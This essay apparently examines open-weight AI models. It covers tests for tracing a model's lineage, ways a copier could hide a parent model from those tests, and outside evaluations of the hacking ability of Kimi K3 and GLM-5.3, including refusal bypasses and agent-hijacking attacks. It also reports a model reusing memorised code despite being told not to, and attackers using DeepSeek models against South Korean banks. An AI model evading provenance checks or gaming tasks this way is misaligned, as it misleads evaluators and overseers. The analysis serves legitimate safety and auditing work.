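Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next step. If someone shuffles the units and rearranges their connections to match, the model gives exactly the same answers. So when two models start training from different random numbers, nothing causes similar units to end up in the same positions. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its units in the same positions as the original model, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights without moving the units around.

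Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Measure how closely the weights of the two models match, position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random, which changes the order of its weights but not its behaviour.
3. Measure how closely the shuffled copy matches the other model.
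4. Repeat the shuffling N times and count the copies that match at least as well as the unshuffled model did. Call this number k.

The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffled copies and none matches as well as the original. Then N = 99, k = 0, and p = 1/100, or 0.01. If the models were unrelated, the original order would be one of 100 equally likely orders, with a one-in-100 chance of giving the best match. If 49 of the copies had matched at least as well, p would be 0.5, and the tester would have no reason to suspect a connection.

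Two unrelated models have about a 1% chance of producing a p-value of 0.01 or lower, so comparing one model with 10,000 unrelated ones would produce about 100 such results. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that two models are 99% likely to be related. Searching a whole model hub requires much smaller p-values. Because p cannot fall below 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of shuffled copies, the tester would have to make a huge number of copies for every pair.

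Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut. For each unit in one model, their program finds the best partner in the other, using every unit once. It then checks whether the partners sit in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (h (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If two neighbours in a layer of four units swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and r is 0.8. In a layer with thousands of units, unrelated models give an r close to 0. A value near 1 is so unlikely by chance that a single comparison can give a tiny p-value.

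The researchers ran these tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and the tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose makers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used in its original training. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

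Llemma is an impressive case, but it doesn't show that the tests would recognise a model as heavily retrained as Composer 2. Anysphere reports far more extra training relative to the original model, though the comparison is rough because tokens and computing are different measures.

The result also doesn't show which model came from the other. Two models can be related because one derives from the other or because both derive from a third. Release dates usually settle this, though they could be misleading if a company kept a model private for a year before releasing it.

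### Hiding a parent from a weight test

Anyone who knows how the simple test works can defeat it by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its hidden units. The disguised copy works as well as before, but its units no longer line up with the parent's. Such tampering can only hide a real connection. Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-value stays valid whatever the suspect's makers did, provided the other model was trained in an ordinary way. A developer testing for copies of its own model can therefore trust a very low p-value without trusting the suspect's makers, though a high p-value is much less informative.

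To catch disguised copies, the researchers devised another test, which lines up the hidden units of two models by how they respond to text and then measures how similar the aligned models are. Unlike the earlier test, it doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. The results were close to zero for every related pair, even when the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch to imitate someone determined to hide the copying.

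The test also works on models of different shapes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B. This would be useful for a bill of materials, because a supplier may reuse only part of a model.

All of these tests require both sets of weights. An outsider can download Kimi K2.5's weights from a model hub but cannot get Composer 2's from Anysphere. A regulator with the power to demand access, or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, could compare the two and publish only the result.

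### Finding a parent from the answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only answers from the suspect model, not its weights. The test compares these answers with those of the possible parent, and also measures how much unrelated models agree with the parent. This baseline is essential because almost any competent model will complete "The capital of France is" the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more than unrelated models do, it is probably a derivative. The test also corrects for the number of comparisons, since more comparisons produce more coincidences.

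On two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. If the suspects included 100 real derivatives, it would find 80 to 90 of them and wrongly flag between four and ten other models. That is accurate enough to justify questioning a company, but not to prove that it copied a model.

The precision would be lower in a search where few of the suspects are derivatives. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test detects 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. If half of 1,000 suspects were derivatives, 94% of the flagged models would be derivatives. If only ten were, the test would flag eight or nine of them along with about 50 unrelated models, and its precision would fall to about 15%.

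The models in the study were also small, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b is about 29 times as large as the largest of them. Larger models might be harder to tell apart if they all become good enough to give the same correct answers, or easier if they have more distinctive habits, and the published accuracy doesn't show which is more likely.

Other researchers look for a fingerprint, a set of unusual prompts to which the parent and its derivatives respond in a characteristic way. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes between services that reveal the suspect model's probability for each possible next token and those that return only text. *Stemma* (2026) is designed for services that return only text, although it needs the parent's scores for each possible next token to construct the fingerprint. Anyone who can run an open-weight parent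 can obtain these scores, while often only the developer can obtain them for a hosted parent.

*Stemma* allows for ordinary changes to the suspect model, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to evade the test by detecting the special prompts, filtering them or altering the answers. That assumption is reasonable for a company that only left a name out of a blog post, but a company trying to conceal a parent model could block the prompts as soon as it learned what they looked like.

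### Why distillation is harder to trace

A distilled model (the student) can differ from the model whose outputs it was trained on (the teacher) in its number of layers, its tokenizer and its random starting weights, so there may be nothing in its weights to match to the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent of its teacher. Their tests would correctly find no shared origin for the weights even if most of the student's capabilities came from the teacher.

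A test based on answers has a better chance, since the student learns to imitate the teacher. But two models can answer alike because they trained on the same public text, some of which other AI models wrote. A student with several teachers would also resemble each of them less. Even if such a test flagged a student, it would not show whether the student's makers had copied the teacher's weights or trained on its outputs.

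No one seems to have measured error rates for detecting distillation in finished models, comparable to the figures from Nikolić and colleagues for derivatives in general. Measuring them would require many models whose teachers are known for certain, along with similar models that never had those teachers. Developers rarely disclose which teachers they used, particularly when a teacher's terms of service forbid distillation. An accusation of distillation based only on how a model writes should therefore carry little weight.

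Developers of hosted models have better evidence because large-scale distillation requires a great many requests to their servers, which leave traces in the teacher's records rather than in the student's weights. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The House chairmen write that federal investigations found networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts behind this kind of harvesting.

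Even with those records, detection is difficult. O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports an expert's view that sharing information could help American laboratories pick out unauthorised distillation from the vast volume of legitimate requests. A campaign spread across several companies' services may look ordinary to each company.

A developer whose weights are public does not have these records, because someone can download the teacher, generate millions of answers on private machines and train a student on them. If the person rents the teacher from a hosting company instead, that company may see nothing odd about a customer generating a lot of text.

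This makes one side of the political argument particularly hard to check. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry responded to American complaints by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The claim may well be true, and many open licences would allow such distillation. But where the companies used downloaded weights, the Chinese developers would have no account records to prove it.

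Composer 2 may descend from one model through its weights and from another through distillation. Its weights come from Kimi K2.5, and the House chairmen noted in April that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, was among the companies publicly accused of distilling American models. An auditor with access to Composer 2's weights could probably confirm the link to Kimi by comparing the two models' weights, but could not use that method to find out whether Kimi had learned from an American model.

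| Evidence of a parent or teacher | What the investigator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parent or bill of materials | An honest and well-informed supplier | The supplier omits the parent or doesn't know it |
| Leftover names and tokenizers | Access to the product | The company removes the name; unrelated models can share a tokenizer |
| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights | The suspect is hosted, or is a distilled student |
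| Answer comparison | The possible parent and the suspect's answers | The company alters the answers; unrelated models can agree |
| Account records | The teacher's logs | The student's makers ran the teacher privately |

### What a known parent adds to an inability claim

Lineage tests do not measure scores, so they don't reduce uncertainty about C(B), the best score achievable with budget B. Proof that Composer 2 comes from Kimi K2.5 shows that Moonshot's weights reached a popular coding product, but not whether that product is better than Kimi at breaking into computers. We can't tell from Moonshot's test results for Kimi either, because Anysphere did so much further training.

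Lineage matters more once someone has found a dangerous model. Suppose a model of unknown origin appears on a hub and passes a test that several developers had claimed their models could not pass. It refutes a developer's claim only if it derives from that developer's weights and the modification cost no more than B. Comparing weights could identify the parent, and the other developers could then leave their safety cases unchanged, at least until someone tried the same modification on their models.

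Nikolić and colleagues also suggest using their test to find derived models after someone discovers a vulnerability in the original. A developer that learned of a hidden backdoor in its published weights could not patch other companies' copies, but it could warn the companies whose products appeared to contain the model.

Lineage can also help an evaluator with a limited budget for capability tests decide which models to test first. Among Kimi K2.5's derivatives, Composer 2 would be a high priority because Anysphere retrained it so heavily and because writing software and finding flaws in it draw on related skills. However, an outside laboratory would have to test Composer 2 through Cursor, and could not remove its refusals or retrain it without Anysphere's help.

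The case is also relevant to the budgets that developers assume attackers have. At $2 per chip-hour, training gpt-oss-120b cost about $4.2 million. A company that used three times as much computing to retrain it, as Anysphere says it did with Kimi, would spend about $12.6 million, more than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker. Anysphere had an ordinary commercial reason to retrain an open-weight model on this relative scale, much like the hypothetical biology start-up in METR's review of gpt-oss. Unlike that start-up, Anysphere has not released the resulting weights, so an attacker cannot download them and train them further.

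An inability claim can be ambiguous about whether it covers students distilled from the open-weight model. If a student reached the dangerous score, the developer could say, perhaps correctly, that no modified version of its own weights had done so. Developers should state in advance whether the claim covers students as well as modified copies. If it does, they should also admit that they will probably never hear about most of the students.

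## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and outside testing of published weights

Even when a model's parent is known, someone has to run the model on difficult tasks to find out what it can do. This testing is the one source of evidence that improves when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can test the weights without permission, and can test exactly the same weights again two years later with better tools. A hosted model may have changed or disappeared by then.

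The best recent examples come from hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) released a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, four days before the weights. They almost certainly tested a hosted version, since CAISI (2026) says Kimi K3's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests. The assessment mentions no fine-tuning or refusal removal, and the testers would have needed Moonshot's help to do either.

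One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to write code that exploits 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Levels of success range from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to arbitrary code execution, which means getting the target to run whatever the attacker likes. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 (Z.ai's open-weight model from June) scored 24.4%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

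The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best hosted models. The average matters when ranking models, but an attacker who can start again needs only one complete run. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten more attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The network was an easy target, with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in deliberately. Even so, if Moonshot had claimed that Kimi K3 could not take over such a network, this one run would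 have refuted the claim.

The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain its lower scores.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

AISI also estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with hosted ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. To measure the gap, AISI finds a hosted model that performs about as well as the open-weight model and counts the months between their release dates.

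The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall on a network either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job, and the number of steps completed doesn't distinguish the two.

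AISI did not fine-tune the models or remove their refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers asked again. AISI says it made no special effort at elicitation and so probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. "Slightly" seems optimistic to me, since nobody can know the size of the error without trying harder to elicit the models' capabilities.

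CAISI puts many tests on a single scale, on which 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them, because its odds of success are 10 to 1 rather than 1 to 1. Kimi K3's place on this scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

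The estimated lag gives defenders months to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It is of little use for checking an inability claim, because hosted models keep improving while T, the score at which a model becomes dangerous, stays fixed. An open-weight model could remain four months behind the hosted models and still pass T.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

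The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was soon out of date as a guide to open-weight models. In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after delaying it by two weeks for more safety testing. By the end of October, two government institutes, a competing developer and a security company had published their own tests of the model.

On 17 September, CAISI published an evaluation describing GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date, about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16 (61%) on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32% two months earlier.

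Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. In it, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help, like Claude Mythos Preview, the hosted model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. A conventional statistical test would need about 4,400 attempts per model to have a good chance of distinguishing rates this close, so "near Mythos" is a safer description than "just behind Mythos".

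Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues that models like GLM-5.3 need safeguards, so it benefits if the model looks dangerous. But it has no commercial reason to exaggerate how close a free model comes to its own. CAISI's estimate also fits Anthropic's result fairly well, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios modelled partly on real incidents. Each requires a chain of dependent steps, and the model has to choose a route and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model went from one compromised application to internal services, built alternative connections through the network and repaired its own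 scripts. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them, and the model never refused. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, similar test.

### How one model scored 0.61 and then 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench. On 2 October it had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute then tested GLM-5.3, which scored 0.61 out of 16. GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80.

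The testers read the logs and found that this result was not enough to conclude that the rumours about GLM-5.3 were wrong. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that grades the exploits, so any working exploit it wrote on those tasks would have received no credit. The logs also contained its reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges.

The testers changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model, and then ran both GLM models again. The harness now sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, kept new reasoning in the context, and explicitly requested reasoning mode. Because the testers changed all three settings at once, they don't know which one mattered.

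| | First run, out of 16 | After the changes | Tasks with the highest level of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (for comparison) | 5.22 | Not rerun | 1 of 41 |

GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold without any change to its weights, and its rank went from last to first. GLM-5.2 barely improved, so the original settings had affected the two models differently, and applying the same correction to both scores would not have fixed the error. The laboratory had used the same settings before without obvious trouble.

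The run on GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679 at commercial prices. The model achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of the eight best results, at a cost of about $97 per exploit. Many universities and security companies can afford such a run to check a developer's statements about a model, and so can criminals.

The exploits worked on V8 alone, without the other protections that surround it in a real browser. The flaws were already public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen descriptions of them in training, so the test doesn't show that the model can find new ones.

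### Why the results differ

All the tests of GLM-5.3 found it strong for an open-weight model, but their results differ on how close it comes to the best hosted models. It looks nearly equal to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test and far behind GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's. This is partly because Mythos Preview is several months older than GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that Anthropic measured single exploits, while Irregular measured long attacks, in which one bad step can ruin the rest.

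Epoch AI, a research group, stresses in its analysis of Mythos Preview that finding a flaw is different from exploiting it. A model can be good at noticing suspicious lines of code but poor at turning them into an attack.

The scoring rules differ as well. CAISI's score of 9.8 points for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt. A model with a 20% chance of success on a single attempt has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.70. Given the different rules, the three scores agree quite well.

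The size of the lag is uncertain. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability and places GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best hosted models, while CAISI estimates four months. The estimate depends on which tests go into the average, so a difference of two or three months is not very surprising.

A model can also get the right answer by remembering it, even without internet access. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model reconstructed from memory played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, which does not work on private software it has never seen. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

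### What testers did to the model first

For an inability claim, it matters a great deal whether testers fine-tuned a model or removed its refusals before they tested it.

| Test | Refusals | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US governments, Kimi K3 | Left in place; did not prevent the attacks | None reported |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Left in place; testers repeated refused requests | None |
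| CAISI, GLM-5.3 | No removal mentioned in news accounts | None mentioned in news accounts |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.3 | Testers bypassed safeguards with simple techniques | None reported |
| Irregular, GLM-5.3 | Left in place; none encountered | None reported |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 | No removal reported | None reported; testers changed only the harness |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. FAR.AI published software that removes the safeguards in several ways and measures the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, its refusal rate and the quality of its writing. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, removing the safeguards substantially increased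 dangerous capabilities, and the gap was wider for larger models.

A simple calculation suggests why size matters. Let q be the share of dangerous tasks that a model solves when it tries, r the share it refuses, and d the ability it loses when someone removes its refusals. The intact model scores q(1 − r) and the modified one scores q − d, so

safety gap = (q − d) − q(1 − r) = qr − d

Suppose that a model refuses 80% of requests and loses three percentage points of ability when modified. If it can solve 30% of the tasks, it scores 6% intact and 27% modified, a gap of 21 points. If it can solve 60%, it scores 12% and 57%, a gap of 45 points. The second gap is larger because the model can solve more of the tasks, not because its refusals are weaker.

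A refusal rate of 80% is realistic. The models in Lin and colleagues' comparison refused even more often before abliteration.

Under the formula, removing refusals doesn't help if the model never refuses. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, so r was zero and the gap was −d. Abliterating it first would probably have lowered its score slightly. The same is roughly true of AISI's tests, where refusals were rare and a second request got past them.

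The larger omission is fine-tuning on specialist material. In the chemistry experiment with Llama 3.3, this fine-tuning raised the score far more than removing refusals had lowered it. I know of no published test that gives GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 comparable training in hacking. So the tests show what an attacker can do with these models for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, but not what one could do with a seven-figure budget.

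### What successes and failures prove

C(B) is the best score that anyone can get from the weights with a budget of B. Suppose that testers have tried n versions of a model, each within that budget, and measured scores s₁ to sₙ. Then

L = max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ C(B)

A new test can raise the lower bound L but cannot lower it. The claim that the model cannot reach the dangerous score T is false once L reaches T, and unproven while L is below T.

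The first score of 0.61 in the Japanese test was a valid lower bound on what GLM-5.3 could do, and would have misled only someone who took it as the maximum. The second run raised the bound to 8.34, and CAISI's test raises it to about 9.8 if its best-of-three rule is acceptable. Japan's institute draws the same conclusion about its own method. Users can change the information, tools and number of attempts they give an open-weight model, so failing to see an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks it.

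ExploitBench runs the code the model submits, so a false success is unlikely. A multiple-choice score could include lucky guesses, and a score on familiar code could come from memory. Testers who find a surprising success should repeat the test on new material before declaring that a claim has failed.

Failures can at least limit how often a model succeeds under the conditions of the test. Suppose that testers make 60 attempts at a dangerous task and all of them fail. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The highest value of p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

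(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly this upper limit. Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of 41 flaws, so the same method puts its success rate below about 7% for similar flaws and the same setup.

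Even at a success rate of 4.9% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need to see about 58,000 failures in a row to be confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts had less than a 5% chance of any success.

The calculation also assumes that the 60 attempts resemble what real attackers would try. If all 60 used the released file with the same harness, the testers examined only one version of the model, and the result provides almost no evidence about a version that someone has retrained on exploit code for a month. Repeated tests can mislead even without retraining. In GLM-5.3's first run in Japan, the failures on the 32 ungraded tasks had a common cause in the settings, so another thousand runs with those settings would mostly have repeated the mistake.

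CAISI found a related pattern when it tested GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to make an AI agent do something malicious. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, but they were a poor sample of what a persistent attacker would do. Testers who refined their attacks over successive rounds had some success, although GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models did.

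I would therefore put more weight on one failure by a skilled team that had spent most of B training the model than on hundreds of failures by the released file. Even that failure would not prove the claim, but it would rule out one approach that an attacker might plausibly have taken.

### Reports from users, companies and leaderboards

Official institutes test only a few models. For the rest, the evidence comes mostly from security companies' blog posts, forum discussions, public leaderboards and the scores on model cards. These reports appear quickly, and others can check them because the weights are public.

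Reports that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos at finding software flaws were only partly right. They spread soon after the model came out in June 2026, and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, attributed them to tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting in *The Wall Street Journal*. In July, AISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, on short tasks, some of which involve researching software flaws. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than a third of the leading US models' average.

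Neither result directly contradicts Semgrep's test, which covered one narrow skill at which GLM-5.2 may have matched Mythos. But the broader conclusion that a free model had caught up with Mythos at hacking was wrong. Two months later, GLM-5.3 came much closer to justifying that conclusion.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who said that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. AISI's testers then found that safeguards barely hindered them, and Fasano and colleagues later found the same with GLM-5.3. The forum users were right that the model complied easily, but their posts were not evidence of how well it could hack.

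Outsiders can also check developers' own announcements. The Japanese institute came within about 4% of Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 once its settings were right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The maintainers of the affected programs can confirm or reject each one. A confirmed flaw would be good evidence of what the model can do together with Z.ai's engineers and tools, but not of how much of the work the model did.

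Leaderboards are better for comparing models under the same conditions than for finding the most a model can do. Epoch AI's index, for example, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Leaderboards can also become too easy for the strongest models, so that two models get similar scores even when one is far more capable. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model properly. ExploitBench appeared soon afterwards.

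Of these public reports, the scores on modified models' model cards come closest to measuring C(B), because the models' makers have at least changed the weights, but they are also the easiest to misread. Suppose someone fine-tunes GLM-5.3 on exploit code and reports 10 points on ExploitBench, compared with the 8.34 that the Japanese institute measured for the original. The training might have helped, but a different harness or two extra attempts per task could produce the same improvement, as the spread between existing scores for the unmodified model shows.

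To tell these explanations apart, the uploader would have to run the original model in the same harness, with the same number of attempts, and publish the logs. Otherwise another laboratory has to repeat both tests. That would cost about $1,400 at the Japanese institute's prices, so a hub or a government institute could afford to do it for any modified model with a striking score.

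## Incidents and exposed servers that reveal an open-weight model in use

On 30 September 2026, news broke that someone had hacked several South Korean banks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that at least seven financial institutions had lost personal data on at least 68,000 people. The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program for testing network security, connected to a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. If investigators can identify the model, an incident like this can show that someone is using an open-weight model to hack, whereas laboratory tests can show only that the model is able to.

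### What the attacker took from the banks

Most of the known victims were customers of two banks. Shinhan Bank reported that its breach affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for two other large banks, with 119 customers affected at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, adds that the attacks exposed credit card information and caused some outages.

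The attacker got this data from side services, such as one for loan enquiries, not from the banks' core systems. In an analysis cited by 김 and 최 (2026, *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*), the South Korean security company S2W suspects that the services did not properly check what each user was allowed to see. Such flaws are common, and people exploited them long before language models existed.

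The total may still grow. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, lists at least nine banks as targets, while the police investigation opened with seven firms. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), nobody had confirmed the full extent of the breaches or the amount of stolen data in the days after the news broke.

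### How investigators identified the model

The first clue was the name ARTEX in a Chinese page title on some of the attacking servers (정, 2026, *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*). This identified the tool but not the model, because ARTEX sends its work to whichever outside model the user has chosen, such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. S2W then found that one of the attacking addresses had hosted both an ARTEX control panel and a relay program for connecting ARTEX to AI models.

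The American security company CrowdStrike named the model on 7 October, in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to Coker, CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address, where the attacker had left a folder publicly accessible. A document in the folder contained the address of a second server, in Hong Kong. Open folders on that server held ARTEX's settings and the saved history of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike reported that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions.

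CrowdStrike's much-quoted "moderate confidence" applies to its description of the attacker, not to the model. The separate findings vary a good deal in how firm they are:

| Question | Finding | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Do the files belong to the bank attacker? | Yes | High confidence, because the targets in them overlap with the banks in earlier reports |
| Which model drove ARTEX? | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | CrowdStrike states it without a qualifier, and had the settings files |
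| How did the attacker reach the model? | Through a company that resells access | "Likely" |
| What kind of person was it? | A Chinese speaker who wanted money | Moderate confidence |
| Did AI carry out the theft itself? | Not settled | S2W says this needs an official investigation |

If the attacker did use a reseller, the model's name is less certain, because a settings file records only which model the customer asked for. A reseller could send the requests to a cheaper model and return the answers under the DeepSeek name, and the customer might never notice. The tests that compare a suspect model's answers with a known model's could in principle check this, if the saved sessions contain enough text.

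News coverage of the breaches also tended to confuse Claude Code, a program, with Claude, a model. Many headlines said that the attacker used Claude. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, but users can connect it to others, and Bot Mutiny points out that some of this attacker's sessions apparently ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. A count of incidents based on headlines could therefore attribute an open-weight model's work to a hosted one.

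Investigators learned much less about the person. In one session, the user asked for a CV and gave an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province. According to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026), that age did not match a date of birth given earlier, and CrowdStrike could not firmly tie the details to the attacker. *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화* (서, 2026) reports that the police expanded their team from 28 to 43 people on 9 October. They had not publicly identified a suspect.

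It is unusual to know which model an unidentified attacker used, but attackers commonly go unidentified. The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) cites official data showing that the attacker remains unidentified in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024.

### An open-weight model used as a hosted service

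DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but this attacker probably rented access to one rather than running a private copy. If so, whoever hosted the model handled the attacker's prompts and may have kept them. The breaches are therefore evidence that criminals use DeepSeek's models, but only weak evidence about private copies.

The reseller makes those records harder to use. If it bought access from DeepSeek, DeepSeek's logs would list the reseller as the customer and mix the attacker's prompts with those of the reseller's other customers. DeepSeek could search for prompts that mention the banks, but it could not ban the attacker's account because the attacker had none with DeepSeek. Unless the reseller cooperates, one with many customers can hide any one of them about as well as a private copy would.

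Other attackers have combined models in a similar way. On 29 October, CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that another group had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model against several high-value targets. Deepwatch, another security company, describes a campaign in which suspected Chinese state operators used DeepSeek-v4-pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. The campaign targeted government systems and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. When attackers use two models together, it is hard to tell which one supplied the ability the attack depended on.

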